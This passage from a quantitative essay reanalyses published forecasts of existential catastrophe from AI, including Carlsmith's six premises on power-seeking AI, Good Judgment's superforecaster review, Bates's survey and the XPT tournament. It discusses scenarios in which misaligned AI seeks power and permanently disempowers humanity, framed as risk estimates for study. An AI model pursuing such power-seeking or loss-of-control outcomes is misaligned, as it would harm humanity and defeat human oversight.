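The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the Future Fund, which never published an unconditional estimate of its own. In the comparison that Hadshar gives, the institute attributes to the fund a 5.8% chance of existential catastrophe, with the date 2070. It assumed that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100. That is 40 percentage points in 57 years, and 2070 comes 27 years after the start:

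20% + 40% × 27/57 ≈ 38.9%

38.9% × 15% ≈ 5.8%

The same method applied to the lower prize thresholds gives an arrival probability of 19.5% and a product of 1.4%, which also matches the institute's table.

The straight line is a reasonable guess, but Beckstead thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year now as in a given year at the end of the century, with a steady decline in between. A forecast of that shape that reaches 60% by 2100 gives close to 20% by 2043, as it should, and about 41% by 2070. The product is then 6.2%, so the institute's figure is still about right.

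Beckstead's 2070 is a deadline for AGI to arrive, and he set none for the catastrophe. The 5.8% is therefore the chance that somebody builds AGI by 2070 and a catastrophe follows at any time afterwards. The chance of a catastrophe by 2070 must be lower, unless every such catastrophe would happen by then. The 5.8% also leaves out the risk from AGI built after 2070. If the same 15% risk applies to any AGI built by 2100, the total is 9% (a 60% chance of AGI by then × 15%).

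Beckstead was slightly less worried than Ord when their estimates are compared on the same basis, although his 15% is higher than Ord's 10%. The 15% assumes that AGI is built, and Ord's estimate on that assumption was 20%. Ord's 10% includes the chance that AGI is not built. Beckstead's equivalent total, for AGI built this century, was about 9%, close to Ord's figure for a period 20 years longer.

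### Answering the conditional question by division

Some entrants instead had an unconditional forecast and needed a conditional one. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest, used figures from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. In May 2023 its forecasters gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to a failure of AI. Multiplying the two gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

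Neither forecast assumed AGI by 2070. The entrants took the probability of that from a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which put it at more than 65%, and divided:

17% / 65% ≈ 26%

They used the 26% as the probability of an AI catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

The 17% is too large a numerator for this division because it covers every AI catastrophe by 2100, including any caused by AGI that arrives in 2080 or by AI that falls short of AGI. If those catastrophes account for 4 of the 17 percentage points, the correct calculation is 13% divided by 65%, which is 20%.

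The denominator has a different weakness, because the 65% came from Cotra rather than the Metaculus forecasters. If the forecasters thought AGI by 2070 was 90% likely, their 17% would imply a conditional estimate of at most 19%. Cotra's 65% was also a lower bound, and a larger denominator would again reduce the result. All three errors bias the 26% upward.

A 10% fall in population is also far short of an existential catastrophe, so the entrants estimated what share of AI catastrophes would be unrecoverable. They divided AI catastrophes into scenarios according to how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system dominated and whether its goals matched human ones. They estimated that 22% of AI catastrophes would be unrecoverable and involve loss of control. Another 23% would be unrecoverable without loss of control, for instance because people used AI to engineer a pandemic.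 Multiplying each share by 26% gave 5.7% and 6.0%, or 11.7% in total.

The 5.7% is the probability, given AGI by 2070, of an existential catastrophe that involves loss of control, which is what the contest asked for. The entrants mislabelled it as the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control. They thought 35% of AI catastrophes would involve loss of control, so the probability that such a catastrophe is existential is 22% divided by 35%, or about 63%.

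The entrants made a second, more important error when they checked their 11.7% against a Metaculus figure of 12% for AI catastrophes that kill at least 95% of humanity. They found the two similar, but their figure assumed AGI by 2070 and the Metaculus figure did not. Multiplying 11.7% by the 65% probability that AGI arrives by then gives 7.6%, about two-thirds of the Metaculus figure.

The mistakes affect the 5.7% estimate but not the authors' main argument, which was that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to AI catastrophes without loss of control. As they pointed out, changing the 26% changes all their estimates by the same factor, so the two kinds of catastrophe remain about equally likely.

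### Bates and the geometric mean

Alex Bates accepted the Future Fund's assumption that AGI arrives but disputed its 15% estimate. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), he argued that forecasters who multiply a single best guess for each step towards catastrophe ignore how unsure they are about those guesses.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that AGI has been invented, they gave probabilities for six further steps, including how hard it would be to give AI safe goals and whether AI would gain enough power to disempower nearly everyone. Bates adapted the steps from Carlsmith's six premises, dropping the one about whether such AI becomes possible and adding one to set aside catastrophes that people deliberately order an AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, not far from Beckstead's 15%.

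Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six answers together. A single very low answer makes the product tiny, however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results. The geometric mean of 5,000 numbers is the 5,000th root of their product. It gives much more weight to very small values than the ordinary (arithmetic) mean does.

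The 1.6% also assumes that AGI exists, so the comparable figure from Ord is his 20%, not his 10%. Multiplying it by the 39% chance of AGI by 2070 implied by Beckstead's figures gives an unconditional 0.6%.

A serious objection to using the geometric mean here is that someone who is unsure how large a risk is should take the arithmetic mean of the possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. This is the law of total probability again, applied to possible levels of risk instead of to whether AI arrives.

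Suppose a factory makes two types of machine in equal numbers. One type fails 1% of the time and the other 49%, and a buyer cannot tell which she has. About 250 out of 1,000 machines will fail, so her probability of failure should be 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 7%, and she would lose heavily if she bet at those odds. The geometric mean of the chances that the machine works, 99% and 51%, is 71%. The two geometric means add up to 78%, but the probabilities should add up to 100% because the machine must either fail or work.

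The simulations do not lower the arithmetic mean. When a computer draws each step independently, the average of the products should be close to the product of the averages, here 18.7%. Bates reported that the simple average was close to the Future Fund's estimate.

Bates acknowledged that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and said the Future Fund had not made clear whether it would bet on the mean, the median or something else. He cared more about the distribution than about any single summary of it. He thought we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, so a funder who prepares for the average risk may be preparing for a world that doesn't exist. He recommended separate plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds, and more research into which one we live in.

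That is sensible advice for a funder who can learn more before committing its money, but it does not justify the 1.6%. Beckstead had asked for fair betting odds, and for an event that either happens or doesn't, the arithmetic mean gives those odds. By that standard, Bates's survey supports an answer near the Future Fund's own.

Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations in so large a universe. He explained it with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, yet finding none would not be surprising. The average misleads here because it is the expected number of civilisations, while the puzzle is whether any exist. The probability that any exist is one half, which is the arithmetic mean of 100% and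 0%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are already probabilities, so averaging them does not create the same confusion.

Bates acknowledged that the distribution also has a weakness, since his method can fail if the answers to different steps are related. In a two-step survey where an optimist answers 10% to both steps and a pessimist answers 90% to both, their own totals are 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random also produces totals of 9%, which neither of them believes, and the mean drops to 25%. Bates's respondents may have been consistently optimistic or pessimistic in this way. When he asked them directly for the overall risk, given that AGI is invented, their answers averaged 23.2%, somewhat higher than the 18.7% he got by multiplying the steps.

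## Carlsmith's six premises and the superforecasters who reviewed them

Bates's survey assumed that AGI had been invented, but Carlsmith's report, from which Bates adapted his steps, starts with whether advanced AI becomes possible. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones hold, and set 2070 as the deadline for all six. Because the arrival of advanced AI is a separate factor, a reader can include or exclude it when calculating the overall probability.

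| Premise | What must be true by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Somebody could build APS systems at a realistic cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | Developers have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power against human wishes than to build ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
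| High-impact failure | Systems in use seek power in ways nobody intended and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This goes so far that nearly all humans lose power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. This estimate is unconditional because the 65% accounts for the chance that APS systems are not feasible by 2070.

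Carlsmith took the 65% from forecasting work at Open Philanthropy and from expert opinion rather than arguing for it, and he invited readers to substitute their own number. With the 80%, he allowed for a future in which collections of specialised programs do most of the useful work. On alignment, he thought faults were likely because training selects systems for how they behave and gives developers no direct control over what the systems aim at. But he expected tests to reveal many of these faults, and he expected fear of lawsuits and regulation to make companies wary of releasing systems they did not trust.

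A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought damage on that scale would still fall far short of ending human power, so he put the probability of disempowerment at only 40% even if such damage occurred.

Carlsmith treated all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as when somebody releases a dangerous system by accident.

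### What "given advanced AI" could mean

Assuming that APS systems are feasible by 2070 removes the 65% from the calculation, and the other five probabilities multiply to 7.9%. Assuming strong incentives as well removes the 80% and raises the result to 9.9%. Someone could fairly report either figure as Carlsmith's estimate "conditional on advanced AI", although the second is a quarter higher than the first.

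Neither figure assumes that anyone builds an APS system. No premise covers building alone, and the first premise that requires it, high-impact failure, also requires a trillion dollars of damage. To find the risk given that somebody builds APS systems by 2070, a reader has to estimate the chance that somebody does and divide the overall probability of catastrophe by it. If somebody builds them in exactly the futures with strong incentives, that chance is 52% and the risk is again 9.9%. If a few laboratories would also build them out of scientific curiosity, the chance is higher and the risk moves towards 7.9%. If laws stop developers in some futures with strong incentives, so that the chance is only 40%, the risk is 13%.

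All these figures also count only catastrophes that happen by 2070, so a system that arrives in 2068 has only two years to cause one. Carlsmith noted that later dates would raise his numbers. Beckstead's 15% had no deadline for the catastrophe, so comparing it with Carlsmith's 7.9% overstates their disagreement.

The premise that Carlsmith put at 80% concerns APS systems, which must understand what it would take to gain and keep power as well as act as agents. The remaining 20% includes the chance that something simpler turns out to be just as useful. Some later critics read it as the chance that nobody would try to build AI agents, a figure that seems absurd now that companies are trying. For a reader who is sure that the first two premises will hold and accepts Carlsmith's other numbers, the unconditional estimate is 9.9%.

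Which of two people gives the higher probability can also depend on whether they assume APS systems are feasible. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and two of them arrived at about 2%. Of these two, the philosopher David Wallace gave feasibility only 10%, while an anonymous reviewer gave it 90%. Given feasibility, Wallace's remaining answers multiply to 17% and the anonymous reviewer's to 2.5%. Wallace did not answer the catastrophe premise, so his 17% is the chance of disempowerment. His total is less than half of Carlsmith's, but he thought APS systems would be about twice as dangerous as Carlsmith did if they became feasible.

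### The revision to above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not say which premises had moved.

With feasibility and incentives both at 100% and the other four premises at their original probabilities, the product is 9.9%, so greater confidence that APS systems are coming cannot by itself raise the product above 10%. The extra point or two for scenarios outside the premises could bring the total above 10%, but only if Carlsmith had become roughly 90% sure or more of both early premises. More probably, he had raised his probability for at least one of the other four.

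The disempowerment premise is the best candidate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, had argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith was sympathetic and wrote that he had been thinking about revising this premise to link the two outcomes more closely. Doubling its probability from 40% to 80% would by itself raise the total to 10.3%.

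Calculating a new conditional estimate requires knowing which probabilities changed. If the probability of feasibility stayed at 65%, a total risk of 10% implies a 15% risk given feasibility. If it rose to 90%, the implied risk given feasibility is 11%, not much above the original 7.9%.

### What the superforecasters were asked to do

Good Judgment is a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy gave it a $231,000 contract to have a group of them review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions on the same questions. The Future Fund had started the project, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

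In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions on their own. Good Judgment labelled ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers, and more superforecasters joined. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

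| Premise | Carlsmith's report, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
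| Overall probability given | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible, that developers would want them and that they would be hard to align. They were less confident in the other three premises. These differences nearly cancel out in the probability of the trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 13.5% using Carlsmith's numbers and about 10% using the superforecasters' final medians. Nearly all the disagreement is about whether that much damage would lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance at 38%, and the medians imply 2%.

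Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about values. Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends on what one thinks of a future run by AI. In his response to the results, Carlsmith called this substantially a question of philosophy and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises the product of the six probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%. More of the gap comes from the disempowerment premise, where the two probabilities differ by a factor of eight. Carlsmith wrote that the project had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but that the written reviews had not changed his mind much and that superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about events this far off.

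The questions were also vaguer than those on which superforecasters earn their reputations. Good Judgment's survey closely followed *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the questionnaire for the earlier reviewers, in which Open Philanthropy warned that some of the claims were "imprecisely operationalized". One superforecaster read "strategic awareness" in two ways and gave a set of answers for each reading. Another gave the overall probability as "20% or around 0%".

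### Three totals from one project

Good Judgment also asked about AGI, in wording close to the Future Fund's prize questions. The final medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the median forecast was a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its future potential by 2200.

40% × 6% = 2.4%

The 40% almost equals the 38.9% that the Forecasting Research Institute worked out for Beckstead, so the superforecasters were less worried than he was because they thought AGI would be safer, since they thought it about as likely to arrive. (Superforecasters in a different study gave AGI by 2070 only 13%, under another definition, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.)

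The project therefore offers three unconditional totals, all of which somebody could quote as "what superforecasters think".

| Total | Catastrophe must happen by | AI system | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2070 | APS | Product of six medians |
| 1% | 2070 | APS | Median of overall probabilities |
| 2.4% | 2200 | AGI that exists by 2070 | Product of two medians |

The 0.2% and the 1% are based on the same premises and the same deadline. If every forecaster had multiplied correctly, the two figures would differ only because multiplying the medians does not generally give the median of the forecasters' own products. The product of the medians can also be the higher figure, as in September 2022, when it was 0.9% and the median overall probability was 0.3%.

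The overall probabilities also varied widely. In September 2022 they ranged from zero to 15%, and the mean of the 18 that were plain numbers was 2.6%, about ten times the median. When estimates are this scattered, a few people in the middle of the group can move the median a long way by changing their minds.

The longer horizon could account for the whole difference between 1% and 2.4%. The superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070, so if it arrives by 2070, it will probably arrive after 2043. Many of the resulting catastrophes could easily come after 2070. If six in ten did, the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 would be about 1%.

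Asking about AGI instead of APS systems lowers the estimate in some ways and may raise it in others. In these forecasts, AGI is less likely than APS systems to exist by 2070, and the 2.4% excludes any catastrophe from APS systems in a world without AGI by then. But a system that can do nearly all human work may be more dangerous than one that excels only at hacking or persuasion. The AGI question also covers disasters in which one of Carlsmith's premises is false, such as a loss of control in a world where alignment was fairly easy but somebody was careless.

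It is unclear why the superforecasters thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI to be possible by 2070 (80% versus 40%). Carlsmith observed that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he left open whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. It is also unclear how much of the difference between 0.2% and 1% comes from the order of operations and how much from forecasters whose overall probability did not match the probabilities they gave the individual premises. The individual answers in the public spreadsheet can't be used to separate these effects in the final medians, because they date from September 2022, before the discussion.

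The same uncertainty affects any conditional estimate drawn from the project. Dividing the 1% risk by the 80% chance of feasibility gives a risk of about 1.3% by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then. The superforecasters' own conditional estimate was nearly five times as high, but it was for AGI and had a deadline of 2200.

### Whether long chains give low answers

Some critics think the method makes Carlsmith's estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, named the problem the "multiple stage fallacy". It arises when someone splits a claim into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a very small number. Soares blamed it for the statistician Nate Silver's mistaken forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.

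Multiplying the probabilities is valid, but people may not fully account for the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that three things must go wrong for a catastrophe. Each has a 20% chance of going wrong under competent governments and an 80% chance under incompetent ones. Taken alone, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first failure is evidence that governments are incompetent, so the second should get 68% and, after two failures, the third should get 76%. The correct product is 26%, about twice as high.

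People may also avoid very high probabilities because they seem overconfident. If a cautious person puts every step near 50%, three steps give about 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% falls between those two numbers, close to their geometric mean, and worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

His own probabilities were much higher. On a three-premise version of the argument, which Carlsmith had included in an appendix, he gave 85% for feasibility by 2070, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophe, which multiply to 77%. If feasibility by 2070 is assumed, the other two multiply to 90%. He told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070, so his 90% applies only to AGI that arrives by then.

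Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made a related complaint. He thought the premises focused readers on whether a particular system would disempower humanity, when the harder task is to reach a state in which no developer anywhere will release such a system. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Lifland's overall estimate was 30%. He gave feasibility the same 65% as Carlsmith did, so his estimate given feasibility was about 46%.

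### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith had listed the main versions of the objection in his report. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, which makes the product of their probabilities a lower bound, but he did not think such cases made up most of the risk. He also warned that a shorter argument can hide how many things must go wrong.

He developed this point in his replies to Soares. Some claims do require many separate things to happen, he wrote, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Splitting such a claim into steps is the right way to see how unlikely it is. If one underlying cause makes several steps more likely, the remedy is to give that cause its own premise. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least three separate parts: the AI arrives, alignment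 is hard, and people fail to deal with it.

Soares suggested reversing the method by treating survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. Survival might require 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

Carlsmith replied that this works only if humanity needs all three, and that it would have some chance without one of them. The objection is strong, because if the chance of survival is 30% whenever at least one is missing, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%. Soares's example still shows that splitting an outcome into a chain of steps can lower its estimated probability, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

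Carlsmith conceded to Lifland that the report could have been clearer that every developer must hold back. But he thought that asking about a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, including people misusing AI that works as intended and risks unrelated to AI.

### Testing the objection on the numbers

If adding premises lowers estimates, the same person should give a higher total when there are fewer of them. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version in his appendix. He gave the premises 65%, 35% and 20%, for a total of 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from all six. The shorter version leaves out the need for strong incentives, so it covers at least as many futures and its total should have been at least as high. The difference is small enough to be rounding, but using fewer premises did not appear to raise his estimate. This is a weak test because, as he admitted, he was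 used to thinking in terms of six premises by then.

Soares went in the other direction, from three steps to six. His three-step estimate was 77%, and when he quickly put numbers on all six premises, he got 69%. The drop fits his theory, but it is only about a tenth of his original estimate, much smaller than the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Soares thought a gap that large implied significant disagreement about AI itself, not only about method. Adding steps also lowers the estimate only a little for someone whose answers are all close to 100%, so the effect could be larger for people with moderate views.

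The superforecasters' final medians for the first two premises were 80% and 90%, so a reluctance to go above 50% does not explain their low product. Their 5% for disempowerment lowered the product more than any other number. They may still have conditioned too little on the earlier premises. A forecaster who pictured today's world, instead of one where AI had already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, would give too low a probability for disempowerment. The median for that premise fell from 13.5% to 5% after the group discussed the questions, and the numbers alone don't show whether the discussion improved their conditioning or made it worse.

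In their individual answers from September 2022, the superforecasters gave 18 overall probabilities as plain numbers. Of these, 13 equal or nearly equal the product of the person's own six answers. Another is an average of two sets of answers, so it can't be checked against a single product. Three people gave overall probabilities well above their products: 5% compared with 2.8%, 15% with 0.4%, and 5% with 0.007%. One person gave a lower figure, 12% compared with 16%.

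If the objection is right, upward gaps should outnumber downward ones. The four mismatches fit this pattern, but four is very few. The 13 reviewers who apparently multiplied their premise probabilities can't help test the objection, because they may never have made a separate overall judgement. Good Judgment asked everyone whether they would have given a different answer if estimating the overall probability directly, but the person with the most extreme mismatch declined to make their review public.

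The 6% for catastrophe given AGI came from a single question with no chain of premises. Multiplying the final medians for the last five APS premises gives 0.3%. This gap is weaker support for the objection than its size suggests, because the AGI question also allowed 130 more years and concerned a different kind of AI.

Bates's survey comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same people estimated the risk from the same AI both directly and through a chain of steps. The chain gave 18.7%, about a fifth below the average direct answer of 23.2%, though people who were consistently optimistic or pessimistic across the steps could account for some of that gap. If Carlsmith's numbers were too low by the same proportion, his total would rise from 5.1% to about 6.4%, and his estimate assuming feasibility would rise from 7.9% to 9.8%. Removing feasibility from the chain does not correct the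 bias, because the steps people find hardest to imagine come after it.

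## A forecasting tournament that asked the question both ways

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which it asked participants for the probability that AI causes human extinction as a single question, with no chain of premises. The institute then asked many of the participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070, so the project produced both kinds of estimate.

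The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction caused by AI, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could change their forecasts after discussion. Next, the institute merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

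The institute offered accuracy prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030, because forecasters could not be paid for correctly predicting extinction and a prize for accuracy about 2100 would come too late to motivate them. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts and earned more when they came close. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

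Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting their peers' forecasts, which may have little to do with predicting the future accurately. The superforecasters who did best at it gave a median probability of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Their scores could be a reason to trust the lower figure, although Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

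In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. Some teams explained the low extinction figures by arguing that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. One team pointed out that uncontacted tribes alone number about ten thousand people, twice the threshold.

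Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, the debates had not materially changed either side's views.

All these figures are unconditional. According to Hadshar, the teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way of causing a catastrophe. The tournament forecasts combine the answers to both questions, and the follow-up survey was meant to separate them.

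### The follow-up survey

The institute ran the follow-up between November 2022 and February 2023. The respondents included 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. One question began "Assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arisen by 2070" and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Two other questions were conditional on transformative AI by 2070.

The institute defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. It defined transformative AI as a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. The second definition doesn't mention AI, so growth from any source would count.

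| Median probability | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (tournament answer, no assumption) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The top row includes only people who also answered the follow-up, which is why its figures are lower than the 0.38% and 3% for the whole tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the institute's report as saying that the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed AGI. Those two figures come from different groups, and they imply a less than threefold increase. Among superforecasters who answered both questions, the median rose more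 than fourfold, from 0.225% to 1%. Leaving out about ten superforecasters cut the median by two-fifths, so its exact value deserves little weight.

Extending the horizon from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate given AGI but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The experts apparently thought that if AGI was going to lead to extinction, it would usually do so within a few decades. The superforecasters put most of the danger between 2100 and 2200.

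### Could one person hold all these views?

The law of total probability gives a simple test of whether these medians fit together. A person's total risk must be at least P(C | T) × P(T), because the last term of the law cannot be negative. Dividing both sides by P(C | T) gives a ceiling on the arrival probability:

P(T) ≤ P(C) / P(C | T)

The highest probability of AGI by 2070 consistent with the superforecasters' medians is 0.225% / 1%, or about 22%. For the experts' medians, it is 2% / 6%, or about 33%. Any higher probability would make the extinction risk from worlds with AGI by 2070 greater than the total extinction risk.

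The direct forecasts pass the test. In the follow-up, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and the median AI expert gave 20%, as reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. These forecasts also make it possible to work out the last term:

| If one person held the group's medians | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk of AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
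| Part from worlds with AGI by 2070 | 13% × 1% = 0.13% | 20% × 6% = 1.2% |
| Part from worlds without AGI by 2070 | 0.095% | 0.8% |
| Risk if AGI has not arrived by 2070 | About 0.11% | 1% |

In both columns, about two-fifths of the risk comes from worlds where AGI has not arrived by 2070. This is plausible, because AGI could still arrive before 2100, or less advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A conversion that left out those worlds would give 0.13% for superforecasters instead of 0.225%.

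Dropping it would be far worse for transformative AI. The ceilings there are about 22% for superforecasters and 67% for AI experts, but the two groups gave it only a 3.8% and 15% chance of arriving by 2070. Multiplying 3.8% by 1% gives 0.04%, so about five-sixths of the superforecasters' total would come from worlds without the economic boom. The experts' share would be more than three-quarters. These results make sense if AI can kill people without first making the world much richer.

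The institute did not ask for a conditional estimate of the wider catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity, but the same inequality gives an upper limit. Dividing the superforecasters' 2.13% by their 13% chance of AGI gives a limit of about 16% by 2100, and the limit for AI experts is 60%. Both calculations combine the whole tournament's risk estimates with the smaller follow-up group's arrival forecasts.

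### Another AGI question with a very different answer

During the tournament, the institute had also asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–2013 survey with Müller, would affirm by various dates that AGI exists. The answers suggest that AGI is much more likely than those in the follow-up do.

| Arrival forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
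| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

The different deadlines cannot explain the gap. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, which is higher than the 13% chance they gave that AGI exists by 2070. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 answers gives about 42% for 2070, and the same method gives 62% for AI experts. These figures are nearly twice the respective ceilings of 22% and 33%. Multiplying the 2070 figures by each group's conditional estimate gives 0.42% and 3.7%, well above the groups' stated totals of 0.225% and 2%.

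The choice of arrival forecast also changes the apparent reason for the superforecasters' low total. Dividing 0.225% by 13% gives at most a 1.7% risk of AI extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, while dividing it by 75% gives at most a 0.3% risk if AGI arrives by 2100. The superforecasters appear to doubt that AGI is coming soon under the 13% forecast, but under the 75% forecast they appear to expect it this century and think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

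Astral Codex Ten relied on the Bostrom question and concluded that most participants agreed AGI would arrive by 2100 but disagreed mainly about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. It also quotes a different account from Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters most worried about AI. He said his team disagreed strongly about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and he guessed that about half of this came from disagreement over how powerful AI would become. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype.

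Both accounts could be right if the participants thought Bostrom would affirm AGI long before machines could cheaply replace all human labour. The tournament also had a more specific target, which the institute called "advanced AI". To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for this was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. Arrival looks much less likely when the definition requires an economic effect instead of a set of test results.

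Definitions do not explain everything, though. In the follow-up itself, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, a deadline two years later. Among experts in all fields, the shares were 36% and 61%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists these differences among several signs that the forecasters' views were inconsistent.

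The clearest inconsistency concerns economic growth. AI experts gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2070, but when the institute asked in the same survey whether world output would grow that fast by 2100, their median was 5%. The two questions describe the same event, and allowing 30 more years cannot make it less likely. Using medians doesn't explain the gap, because if every expert had given at least as high a probability for 2100 as for 2070, the median for 2100 would also have been at least as high. Some experts must have contradicted themselves, perhaps because they imagined a future when they read "transformative AI" that they didn't consider when asked only about output.

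Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, which adds to the doubt about the 13% because their definition also centred on replacing human labour. The 40% would fail the consistency test if combined with the XPT superforecasters' 1% conditional estimate. It is unclear whether 13% or 40% better reflects what superforecasters as a group believe.

### Extinction from any cause

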